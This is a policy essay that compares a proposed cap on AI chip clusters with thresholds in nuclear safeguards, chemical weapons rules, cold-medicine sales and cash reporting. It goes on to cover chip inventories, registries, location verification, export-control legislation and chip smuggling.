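Laws on uranium, toxic chemicals, cold medicine and cash all specify how much people may hold, make, buy or deposit before officials check on them. In several of these fields, people have tried to stay just under the threshold by splitting the total into smaller amounts. Much of what officials have learned from decades of dealing with this applies to a limit on chips, although none of the older limits covers something that gets more powerful every year.

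### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, plans its work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The figures allow for material lost during processing.

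Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how small a diversion they must be able to detect. It does not limit possession, and a country may own thousands of significant quantities for peaceful use as long as it accepts inspections. How quickly inspectors must detect a diversion depends on the estimated time a country would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. This is seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA assumes that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs.

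MIRI's limit also involves both a quantity and a time, since 16 H100s would take two years to reach the training cap. Nuclear inspectors return to declared material often enough to catch a diversion in time. But nobody inspects clusters below MIRI's limit, so the two years help only if someone discovers the training run by other means.

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore 2025) points out that people often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum needed to make a bomb. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, its inspectors would need to visit about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change to the figure becomes a political dispute among its members. A chip authority could face the same pressure. If algorithms improved and eight chips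 became the right limit, officials who could barely find clusters of 16 would have a reason not to lower the limit.

*INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for the IAEA's inspection agreements, lets a country ask to exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium, 10 metric tons of natural uranium and 20 metric tons of thorium from inspection. These limits apply to the whole country at any one time, so spreading material over more laboratories doesn't raise them. Exempt material comes back under inspection if its owner stores or processes it with inspected material. Countries that have accepted the additional protocol, a stricter supplementary agreement, must still report where most of their exempt material is and how they use it. The IAEA therefore knows about material it doesn't inspect, which would not be true of small chip clusters under the MIRI draft.

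The 1 kg exemption counts material more heavily the closer it is to being usable in a bomb. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, and uranium below 20 percent counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. The exemption therefore covers about 1.1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or 80 kg enriched to 5 percent, even though the second batch contains four times as much uranium-235. The two formulas give the same result at 20 percent, so an owner can't gain much by diluting material to just below the line. A chip limit could treat gaming cards similarly, with a discount that shrank gradually as their memory and links improved, so that Nvidia would gain less by designing a card to fall just under a cutoff.

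Nuclear rules also address attempts to avoid limits by splitting material into smaller amounts. Britain's additional protocol with the IAEA covers uranium imports of more than ten metric tons, including smaller shipments that together exceed ten tons in a year. Inspectors look for "protracted diversion", in which someone removes a little material at a time until it amounts to a significant quantity. They also know that a country may borrow material from another facility to fill a gap during an inspection, much as a chip owner might move servers between sites.

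### Uranium below the licensing threshold

American law controls uranium and thorium at three levels. Some products, such as certain lenses, are exempt. A general license covers anyone who meets its terms, without an application, and larger holders must apply for a specific license. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Small quantities of source material* lets companies, research and medical institutions and government agencies hold up to 7 kg under the general license, of which no more than 1.5 kg can be in forms that spread easily, such as powders and liquids. They can receive up to 70 kg in a calendar year, of which no more than 7 kg can be in those forms. Without the yearly limits, a firm could use up or pass on its 7 kg every week and handle far more than the rule intended.

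Under this system, regulators lost track of people who held amounts below the threshold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Distribution of Source Material to Exempt Persons and to General Licensees* (2013) reports that the commission knew of six suppliers to small holders in the mid-1980s but could identify only one in 2005. In 1999, Colorado and an organization of state regulators petitioned the commission about a contaminated site operating under the general license, where they calculated that people could receive radiation doses significantly above the public limit. A laboratory the commission hired to study the problem had to rely on voluntary submissions, surveys and internet searches.

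The commission changed the rules in 2013, 14 years after the petition. It required suppliers to get a specific license and report what they distributed, rather than making every small holder register. This approach suits AI chips well, because only a few companies make them and a supplier's report places no burden on the buyer. The MIRI draft doesn't require anyone to register sales of loose chips. That might work well at first, but the American experience with uranium suggests that officials would know less about small holders each year unless suppliers had to report.

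### Toxic chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, groups chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their peaceful uses. Its quantity thresholds are lowest for Schedule 1 chemicals, which have almost no use except as weapons, and highest for Schedule 3 chemicals, some of which industry makes in very large quantities.

| Group | Example | Yearly amount that a country must declare | Yearly amount that brings routine inspection |
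|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Over 100 g, if made for research or medicine | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 metric ton, depending on the chemical | Over ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Over 30 metric tons | Over 200 metric tons |

A country may also have no more than one metric ton of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medicine and testing protective equipment.

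For Schedules 2 and 3, the declaration threshold applies to each plant, whoever owns it. A company that makes 25 metric tons of phosgene at each of four plants has nothing to declare, but one that makes 31 tons at a single plant must declare it. This gap is tolerable because the convention bans toxic chemicals intended as weapons in any quantity, however production is split, and because a member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site even if nobody has declared it. Similarly, the training cap in the MIRI draft applies however many small clusters share the work.

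Separate thresholds for declaration and inspection let inspectors concentrate on larger sites while keeping records of smaller ones. The MIRI draft uses 16 H100-equivalents for both. A government that couldn't inspect so many sites might require registration above 16 chips and regular visits only above 160. But 160 H100s could reach the training cap in 73 days, so the authorities would be relying on the honesty of owners whose sites fall between the two thresholds.

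### Cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose but can also be used to make methamphetamine. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 limits sales without a prescription to 3.6 g per person per day and purchases to 9 g in 30 days. Pharmacies must keep the medicine behind the counter, check identification and log each sale. Nine grams is about 366 standard tablets, more than an adult taking the maximum dose would use in a month, so the limit rarely affects patients.

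Methamphetamine makers responded by sending groups of people from pharmacy to pharmacy, each buying a legal amount, a practice police call smurfing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the results in 2013. Police had found far fewer methamphetamine labs after states and Congress restricted sales, but the number rose again from about 2007 as smurfing spread. Some states then connected pharmacies to a shared database that blocked anyone who had already reached the limit elsewhere. The auditors found that the databases enforced each person's limit but did not reduce the number of labs, because groups could recruit more buyers.

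Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for every purchase. Reports of labs fell in both states afterward, and the auditors concluded that the requirement had probably contributed. Its effect is hard to isolate because Oregon's numbers were already falling before the rule began in 2006. People with a cold also had to see a doctor to buy the medicine, and both states dropped the requirement in 2022. By then, most methamphetamine in the United States came from Mexico, where producers had switched to other ingredients.

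A shared record of chip sales would likewise stop one person from buying 16 H100s from each of ten dealers, but it wouldn't stop ten people from buying 16 each for someone else. Chip buyers are easier to check, however, because very few people spend half a million dollars on processors, while millions buy cold medicine. Officials could ask each chip buyer what the chips were for. Requiring approval for every large purchase would be equivalent to Oregon's prescription rule, but would inconvenience far fewer people.

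### Cash

American banks must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The transaction goes ahead without the customer needing permission. Congress wanted a record that would help investigators find tax evaders and criminals without restricting the many people who use cash lawfully. Banks must count several transactions on the same day as one if they know the transactions were made by or for the same person.

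Since 1986, splitting a transaction to avoid the report has been a crime, known as structuring, even if the money is legal. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, was convicted of structuring after he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each at several banks to pay part of the debt. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

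An offense based on purpose can catch people who have done nothing else wrong. In 2013 the tax authorities seized almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a restaurant in Iowa and regularly deposited less than $10,000 at a time. They later returned it. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of structuring cases and found that the money in most cases came from legal sources. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money that came from illegal sources or was structured to hide another crime.

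The MIRI draft's ban on breaking up clusters to escape monitoring also depends on the owner's purpose. A law could reduce the risk to innocent owners by letting them correct a first violation and reserving criminal penalties for those who also did forbidden training or lied to inspectors. Prosecutors would still need evidence of a pattern. In cash cases, banks provide this evidence by recording transactions and confidentially reporting customers they suspect of structuring. Chip dealers would have to keep similar records and make similar reports, including for sales below the limit.

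Inflation affects the cash threshold much as faster hardware would affect a limit on chips. The government set the threshold at $10,000 in the early 1970s and left it there for more than 50 years, while the dollar lost over 80 percent of its purchasing power. Banks now report many transactions whose equivalents in the 1970s fell below the threshold. These unnecessary reports take up banks' time and money, but a chip rule that gradually covered ordinary computers would bring inspectors into people's homes.

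### Precedents for slowing a breakout

Breakout means racing to a forbidden goal before other countries can react. Scher and colleagues want large clusters in declared facilities partly because other countries could then watch and, if necessary, disable them. They say they will discuss precedents for numerical limits on breakout alongside their rules for chip sites, but the examples there are about declaring, gathering and inspecting weapons.

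The numerical limits cited elsewhere are less similar to a cluster limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It restricted single events, as a training cap would. Each side could also estimate the size of the other's tests from seismic waves, which is impossible with a training run. Even so, disputes over measurement helped delay the treaty's entry into force until 1990.

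The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START I treaty of 1991 limited ships, missiles and warheads, and required the parties to scrap or withdraw some they already had. Scher and colleagues use these treaties to show that countries have accepted limits below their existing strength. The treaties are closer to a chip limit, since a country with fewer weapons can do less in a short time. A limit can also become a target. The naval treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, and the major navies then built cruisers of almost exactly that size.

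A much better precedent is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites it for a different reason, which is that concentrated equipment is easier to attack. It notes that Iran agreed to keep its working enrichment centrifuges at two sites, Natanz and Fordow, and that Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. (The agreement in fact allowed Iran to enrich uranium only at Natanz.) But a requirement to concentrate chips gives a government that fears an attack a reason to keep some of them elsewhere.

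What makes the Iran deal relevant to a cluster limit is how its negotiators chose the numbers. According to Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, they designed the restrictions around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one weapon with the centrifuges it had. In simplified form,

breakout time = (W − S) / R

where W is the enrichment work that one weapon requires, S is the work already done on the uranium in stock, and R is the work the centrifuges can do in a year. The American government's aim was a breakout time of at least a year. MIRI's 730 days come from the same kind of calculation, with the training cap in place of W and the speed of 16 H100s in place of R.

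The Iran deal also limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to at most 3.67 percent. That contains about 7 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. Negotiators cared about this stock because uranium enriched to that level has already been through more than half the work of making it weapons-grade. Existing AI models give a similar head start to someone planning an illegal training run, but a government can't limit the stock of models that people have already downloaded. MIRI's lower cap on further training of existing models tries to make up for this, but an undeclared cluster could reach that cap far sooner than the main cap.

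Iran's limits also applied to declared equipment under close inspection. When Iran exceeded the 300 kg limit in 2019, after the United States had left the deal, inspectors confirmed it almost immediately. Nobody would monitor the 16 chips, so the Iran deal is a stronger precedent for monitoring large sites than for leaving small ones unmonitored.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. *If Anyone Builds It* cites this in support of introducing the chip rules in stages, starting with data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and moving to those above 10,000 in the next 30. The treaty could equally support a permanently higher limit, set where inspectors can reliably find violations. But the 1963 exemption allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to carry out hundreds of further tests underground.

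### How far the comparison holds

Chips are easier to count than most of these items. Plants process plutonium as liquids and powders, and their measurements always contain some error. If a plant handles eight metric tons of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An inspector can count a rack of chips exactly and compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's records.

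Chips also remain after use. A monthly limit works for cold medicine because patients take the tablets, but someone who bought 16 H100s every 30 days would have 192 after a year. A chip rule therefore needs a running total for each buyer, adjusted for resales and disposals. Chips wear out quickly compared with plutonium, which stays usable for thousands of years. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives this as a reason to be more lenient about selling chips to member countries than about selling the machines that make them. A hidden stock of chips would become less useful as it aged, unless its owner could secretly replace them.

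Keeping material in separate places does much more to prevent a nuclear bomb than to prevent illegal training. Eight kilograms of plutonium spread over eight cities can't explode until somebody brings them together, which gives police a chance to intercept them on the way. Chips in eight cities can train one model without being moved, much as the owner of money in several banks can spend it as a single sum. The rules on exempt nuclear material and cash both add up amounts held in different places, and a chip limit that didn't do the same would be easier to evade than those rules.

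The nuclear figures have also been able to stay the same for decades because the physics of a bomb hasn't changed. Moore quotes the physicist Ed Lyman as saying that the IAEA has used its uranium figures since 1980, and a given amount of uranium is about as dangerous now as it was then. The danger of 16 H100s, however, changes with the best algorithm available. If a regulator took 14 years to respond to new evidence, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did, it would be enforcing a chip limit that had long since stopped matching the danger.

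The older laws are generally more lenient where ordinary use is more common. Anyone may deposit any amount of cash, and factories can make 30 metric tons of phosgene a year before they have to declare it, while even small stocks of plutonium need an exemption. Critics of a low chip limit can reasonably argue that AI chips should be regulated more leniently because they run hospital software and animate films. Supporters can reply that nuclear law is strict because of the damage one bomb would do, and that they fear AI could do even more.

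That disagreement also determines how much evasion of a chip limit would be tolerable. Drug and cash laws can be worthwhile even if many people get around them, because closing each lab and imprisoning each launderer does some good. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but that India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, it would not survive even one failure of a chip limit, so the limit would have to be more reliable than any of the laws they could copy has ever had to be.

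## Finding, registering and holding existing chips

When a chip limit takes effect, people will already own millions of AI chips. Officials would have to estimate how many exist, require owners to declare them, compare the declarations with sales records, inspect doubtful sites, and move small clusters to places they can monitor. Article V of the MIRI draft requires this work, and Scher and colleagues explain in an appendix how governments might do it. Each country would search its own territory, and the others would check that it had searched honestly. Checking is harder than searching because the government being checked may be hiding chips itself.

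### How many chips exist

The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put worldwide sales to date at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In April, Epoch AI corrected an error of about 1 million, which it described as around 5 percent of the total, so its estimate by then was close to 20 million. The stock has kept growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total.

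Epoch AI works these figures out from company earnings, analysts' research and news reports. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, it is most confident in its numbers for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's own chips. A running total of sales also includes chips that have since failed. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit speed, so the two methods would give somewhat different totals.

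Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of everything sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Other owners held roughly four to six million H100-equivalents, and many of them are large too. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, has 850 megawatts of data center capacity, enough to run about 600,000 H100s. The rest include Chinese companies, dozens of smaller cloud firms, government-backed projects, scientific laboratories and businesses that want their own hardware.

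Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips outside large data centers. Epoch AI does not track where owners keep their chips, and its separate list of large sites covers only a minority of the world's stock. Scher and colleagues think most of the unlisted chips are in other large data centers, based on a statistical curve fitted to data on known AI clusters. But small clusters are the least likely to be known, so the curve is least reliable at the sizes that matter most for enforcing a limit of 16.

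Even a small share of the chips could make up many clusters. If 1 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents were in groups of about 16, inspectors would have 12,500 groups to find. Epoch AI's April error, a failure to subtract Oracle's chips from those of "other" owners, involved as many chips as 62,500 such groups would hold.

### Declarations and sales records

Once owners have declared their clusters, officials would look for undeclared chips by subtraction:

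missing chips = chips sold − chips scrapped or exported − chips declared

This works much better for one buyer than for a whole country. A 5 percent uncertainty in the national total could hide a very large data center. But if a dealer's records list 64 H100s sold to a company that declares only 40, officials can ask the company to show them the other 24 or prove that it sold or scrapped them.

Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, smaller AI chip companies, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. A purchase as expensive as 16 H100s may also appear in loan documents, insurance policies and tax accounts. Universities' purchases should be especially easy to trace.

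Each resale makes chips harder to trace. Nvidia often sells to a company that assembles servers, which may sell to a distributor, which may sell to a firm that later goes bankrupt and auctions its equipment. Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful in a domestic search for clusters of 1,000 chips or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer.

Foreign inspectors could check samples of these records without seeing every transaction. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible for projects that began before anyone expected a treaty, but a government that expected one could buy through intermediaries.

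Owners of small clusters may need an incentive to come forward. Governments could buy their chips, or offer cheap electricity to those who move them to a monitored site and keep ownership. They could also pay a reduced price for broken chips, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret. These incentives are likely to work best on owners who would rather comply but dislike the cost, and will do little to dissuade anyone planning a forbidden training run.

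### Finding sites of different sizes

Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. For each size of site, the table gives the power demand, MIRI's judgment of whether authorities could find the site, and the methods, other than mandatory declarations, that Scher and colleagues consider very useful in a domestic search.

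| H100-equivalents | Power needed | Can authorities find it? | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Easily | Satellites, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably | Satellites, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | With difficulty | Inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black market monitoring |
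| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Probably not reliably | Payments to owners, sting operations, black market monitoring |

For the sites at the top of the table, satellites can pick out substations, transmission lines and waste heat. Inspectors could also visit every other site that uses a similar amount of power. Scher and colleagues suggest checking that aluminum smelters have not become secret data centers, which is feasible because there are few smelters. Burying the power lines would do little to hide a site, since satellites could see the digging.

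Sixteen H100s need about as much power as two or three home car chargers. Many workshops, restaurants and offices use that much, so electricity records would not help inspectors find the chips. An inspector who enters the right room can identify the servers at once, but would need other information to find the room.

Finding clusters this small depends on investigating people. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of chips, watch repair shops and smuggling networks, and question technicians who install servers. These methods work against people who are still trading chips or hiring technicians, but much less well against someone who bought two servers legally before the agreement, installed them without help and told nobody.

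MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable" and says it chose not to give ease of monitoring much weight. Since such a cluster would need two years to reach the training cap, missing one may matter little. But if the search misses thousands, one owner might control many of them.

### The timetable

Article V's 120-day deadline for moving chips into declared facilities applies to every covered cluster. In their appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a slower process that starts with the largest sites. On the first day, every owner above the limit must report, and inspectors go to all sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to stop anyone from removing chips. Authorities should be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10 and every cluster above 100 by day 100. They then have until the end of the second year to find the rest.

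The two timetables conflict for clusters between 16 and 100 chips, and a final text would need a single timetable for them. The longer period is more realistic, given MIRI's doubts about finding these clusters at all, but it gives owners more time to break the rules.

The staged deadlines closely track the time a cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. By MIRI's calculation, 10,000 H100s take 1.2 days, 1,000 take 11.7 days, 100 take 117 days and 16 take 730 days. However, the deadlines protect only against the smallest clusters in each group. An owner with 99 H100s could reach the training cap in 118 days, leaving time for about six such runs before the two-year deadline, compared with one under Article V's deadline.

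Working in stages lets intelligence services and inspectors build up their capacity, but notes to the online treaty from If Anyone Builds It acknowledge that it also gives governments more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centers. Scher and colleagues would reduce this risk by preparing before the agreement took effect. Authorities would already be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and governments would have buildings ready to receive chips from smaller sites.

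### Moving the chips

Sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are if their owners can make them secure enough to monitor. Clusters below 1,000 would move into a manageable number of shared facilities. Scher and colleagues do not specify which rule applies between those sizes. The answer probably depends on how many sites inspectors can staff.

Chips can be lost or stolen while they are being moved. An H100 costs around $31,000 and is small enough to carry, so a thief or dishonest owner could profit if chips were counted carelessly. International inspectors would accompany all major transfers. They could keep a chain of custody, a record of who held each chip and when, by writing down each chip's serial number before disconnecting it, sealing the crates, logging every handover and checking the numbers again on arrival. If 48 chips left a university and 47 reached the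 data center, investigators would know which journey to examine.

The declared facilities also need space and power. If small clusters held 200,000 H100s, the facilities receiving those chips would need about 280 megawatts to run them. According to the notes to the online treaty, finding large sites could take days or weeks, but centralizing the chips could take longer because it may require building more data center capacity. Owners would be unable to use any chips that had to be stored in the meantime.

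### Chip registries

Consolidation gives officials an inventory of chips as of one date. A chip registry keeps that inventory current by recording each sale, move and disposal. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed such a registry for exported chips, and random inspections to check that the registered owners still had them.

Random checks can be efficient. If an owner has secretly sold a tenth of a large stock, an inspector who asks to see 30 chips chosen at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The required sample is about the same whether the owner registered 1,000 chips or 100,000. Random checks are much less efficient for finding a rare violator among many small owners. If one owner in 1,000 is cheating, inspectors would need about 3,000 random visits for a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one cheat.

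A chip registry needs legal authority, staff and a standard way to record serial numbers, but no new technology. New chips would be the easiest to register because few companies make them. Chips sold years ago are harder to register, since officials would have to start from old sales records and owners' declarations. The MIRI draft does not require owners to register loose chips, so officials could lose track of some when a cluster is broken up and sold.

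In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues examine the wider problem of checking compliance for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, far more than 16. They describe combinations of security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and information from staff, but note that many of these technologies do not yet exist or have not been rigorously tested. For small clusters, a simple ownership record may be the only part of such a system that is ready.

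Governments seem to know much less than a chip registry would tell them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives an independent estimate of Chinese computing capacity, and offers only the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible one. It argues that Washington needs something like a customer identification scheme to enforce its existing rules.

### Location verification

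Location verification tests whether a chip could be at its registered location. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, 2024) describes a method based on response time. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If d is the distance, t the time for the round trip and c the speed of light,

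d ≤ c × t / 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because signals can't travel faster than light. Signals in fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within about 1,000 kilometers. Either distance rules out mainland China. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key to another device.

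The same test cannot distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, or one building from the next, so it would not reveal whether an owner had put 16 chips in a room or 160. Location verification is therefore much better suited to export controls than to a cluster limit. It could still help inspectors keep a registry accurate, since they would have reason to visit any chip that stopped responding or responded too slowly.

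Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already uses this principle, drawing on data from servers as well as communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) reported that in early November 2026 the tool was mainly for managing data centers and did not by default share locations with Nvidia or the US government. Nvidia then required the tool for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, and on November 30 it extended the requirement to all newer AI cloud companies outside the United States.

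TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Even if each is as fast as two H100s, that is only about 1 percent of a stock of 20 million. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to cooperate.

Firmware-based tracking would not be secure even if it were widely used. Scher and colleagues think it could help against individuals and small groups, but not against a determined government. They propose bundling it with performance and security updates, but owners could still refuse the updates. According to the notes to the online treaty, engineers might equip existing chips with stronger controls in one to two years if authorities were already tracking the chips. The notes describe this estimate as optimistic.

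### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips that leave the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 with a six-month deadline for location verification, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, Asianet Newsable reported in *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

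The committee's version was weaker. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes text that gives the Commerce Department a year and lets it choose between technical mechanisms and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman has no legal training but makes the sound practical objection that owners who know when an audit is coming can move chips beforehand, so some inspections should be random. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passed. The text would also allow but not require the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

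By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with two other bills about chip exports. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century. She described the requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so a regular stock count might satisfy it.

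Critics doubt that tracking will work or that buyers will accept it. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". He also recalls that strict 1998 export rules on American satellites led foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. He fears that more restrictions would send more customers to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

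Nvidia's tool makes it hard to argue that country-level tracking is infeasible, though it has not yet been shown to withstand tampering. The point about foreign suppliers is more serious for enforcing a worldwide limit, because an American registry would not cover Huawei's chips. The Chip Security Act also would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where much of the world's stock is, so a government enforcing a cluster limit would need a separate law for those chips.

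### What smuggling says about tracking

Large numbers of advanced AI chips have reached China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of all computing capacity in China, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Scher and colleagues give a similar range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

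Trade figures also suggest large gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. This does not prove smuggling by itself, because customs offices can classify the same goods differently. The Financial Times obtained more direct evidence from sales contracts and company documents. It found that smugglers moved $1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips in three months in 2025, just after Washington tightened the controls, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cited at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

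Even a well-known case can be hard to settle. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies wrongdoing, for more than a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had examined all of Megaspeed's sites and counted every unit. Infobae reported that Nvidia promised in December 2025 to visit the data centers again, but in November 2026 would not say whether it had. Outsiders have no way to check whether a seller's count is accurate.

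This record shows how badly tracking works when officials have little information after a sale. It is weaker evidence about a system with a registry and compulsory inspections, which nobody has tried. Smuggled chips may also be easier to find than they seem. Once the chips were past American controls, their Chinese owners may have installed them in ordinary large data centers. The MIRI draft would also require China itself to search for them.

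The smuggling creates a different problem when countries verify each other's chips, because American sales records list the smuggled chips as sold to buyers in Malaysia or Singapore, not China. If China declared 300,000 smuggled H100s, American inspectors could not tell from the records whether that was all of them or fewer than half. They would have to rely on satellites, informants and visits to suspicious sites, which work best if China has kept the chips together.

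### Forms of custody

Once officials have found the chips, they must decide who holds them and whether anyone may use them. The mildest option leaves a site in private hands, monitored under the terms of a license. Owners keep their property and customers keep their services, but the chips could be running forbidden training again within hours if the government expelled the inspectors.

Moving chips to a declared facility and using them remotely suits smaller owners. But a laboratory that did this would lose physical control of its servers and have to trust the facility with its data, which could be a serious obstacle for a hospital or a defense contractor. Scher and colleagues mention putting the facility in a third country. Other governments would gain more from that arrangement, because the host could seize the chips if their owner's government left the agreement.

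Switching chips off preserves them for later but prevents all use, including harmless use. Inspectors could disconnect the power and seal the racks, though a government that broke the seals could restart the machines quickly. Scher and colleagues also raise the possibility of mutual kill switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia has rejected building such switches into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. The danger would be greater under a treaty, since a false alarm or a stolen code could shut down the chips used by a country's hospitals and businesses as well as its AI developers.

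Destroying chips gives the most lasting protection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep existing chips so that people could continue using today's models. Compensating owners would also be expensive. At the mid-2025 price of an H100, replacing 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $625 billion, though used chips would be worth less. Buying out 200,000 chips in small clusters would cost about $6 billion at the same price.

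The draft does require a departing government to hand over its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable, under supervision. The government must also give 12 months' notice before leaving. Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for this, and they admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that has decided to resume AI development has little reason to give up its chips first, so other countries would have to rely on quickly disabling the sites they knew about.

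## Licensing the large data centers

Companies run commercial AI services from sites with thousands of chips, so a cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents without exceptions would close nearly all of those sites. The MIRI draft avoids this by allowing clusters of any size at sites that governments declare and inspectors monitor. The draft doesn't call this permission a license. It places the duties on governments, which would have to turn them into conditions for the companies that operate the sites. American officials have written similar conditions for data centers abroad, but the most detailed ones are no longer in force.

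### Location, access and separation

Under the MIRI draft, each government must keep a register of its covered clusters, listing each site's location, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and the connections between them. It must send the technical body an updated version at least every 90 days. Sites must also be easy to reach. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to get to any of them within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

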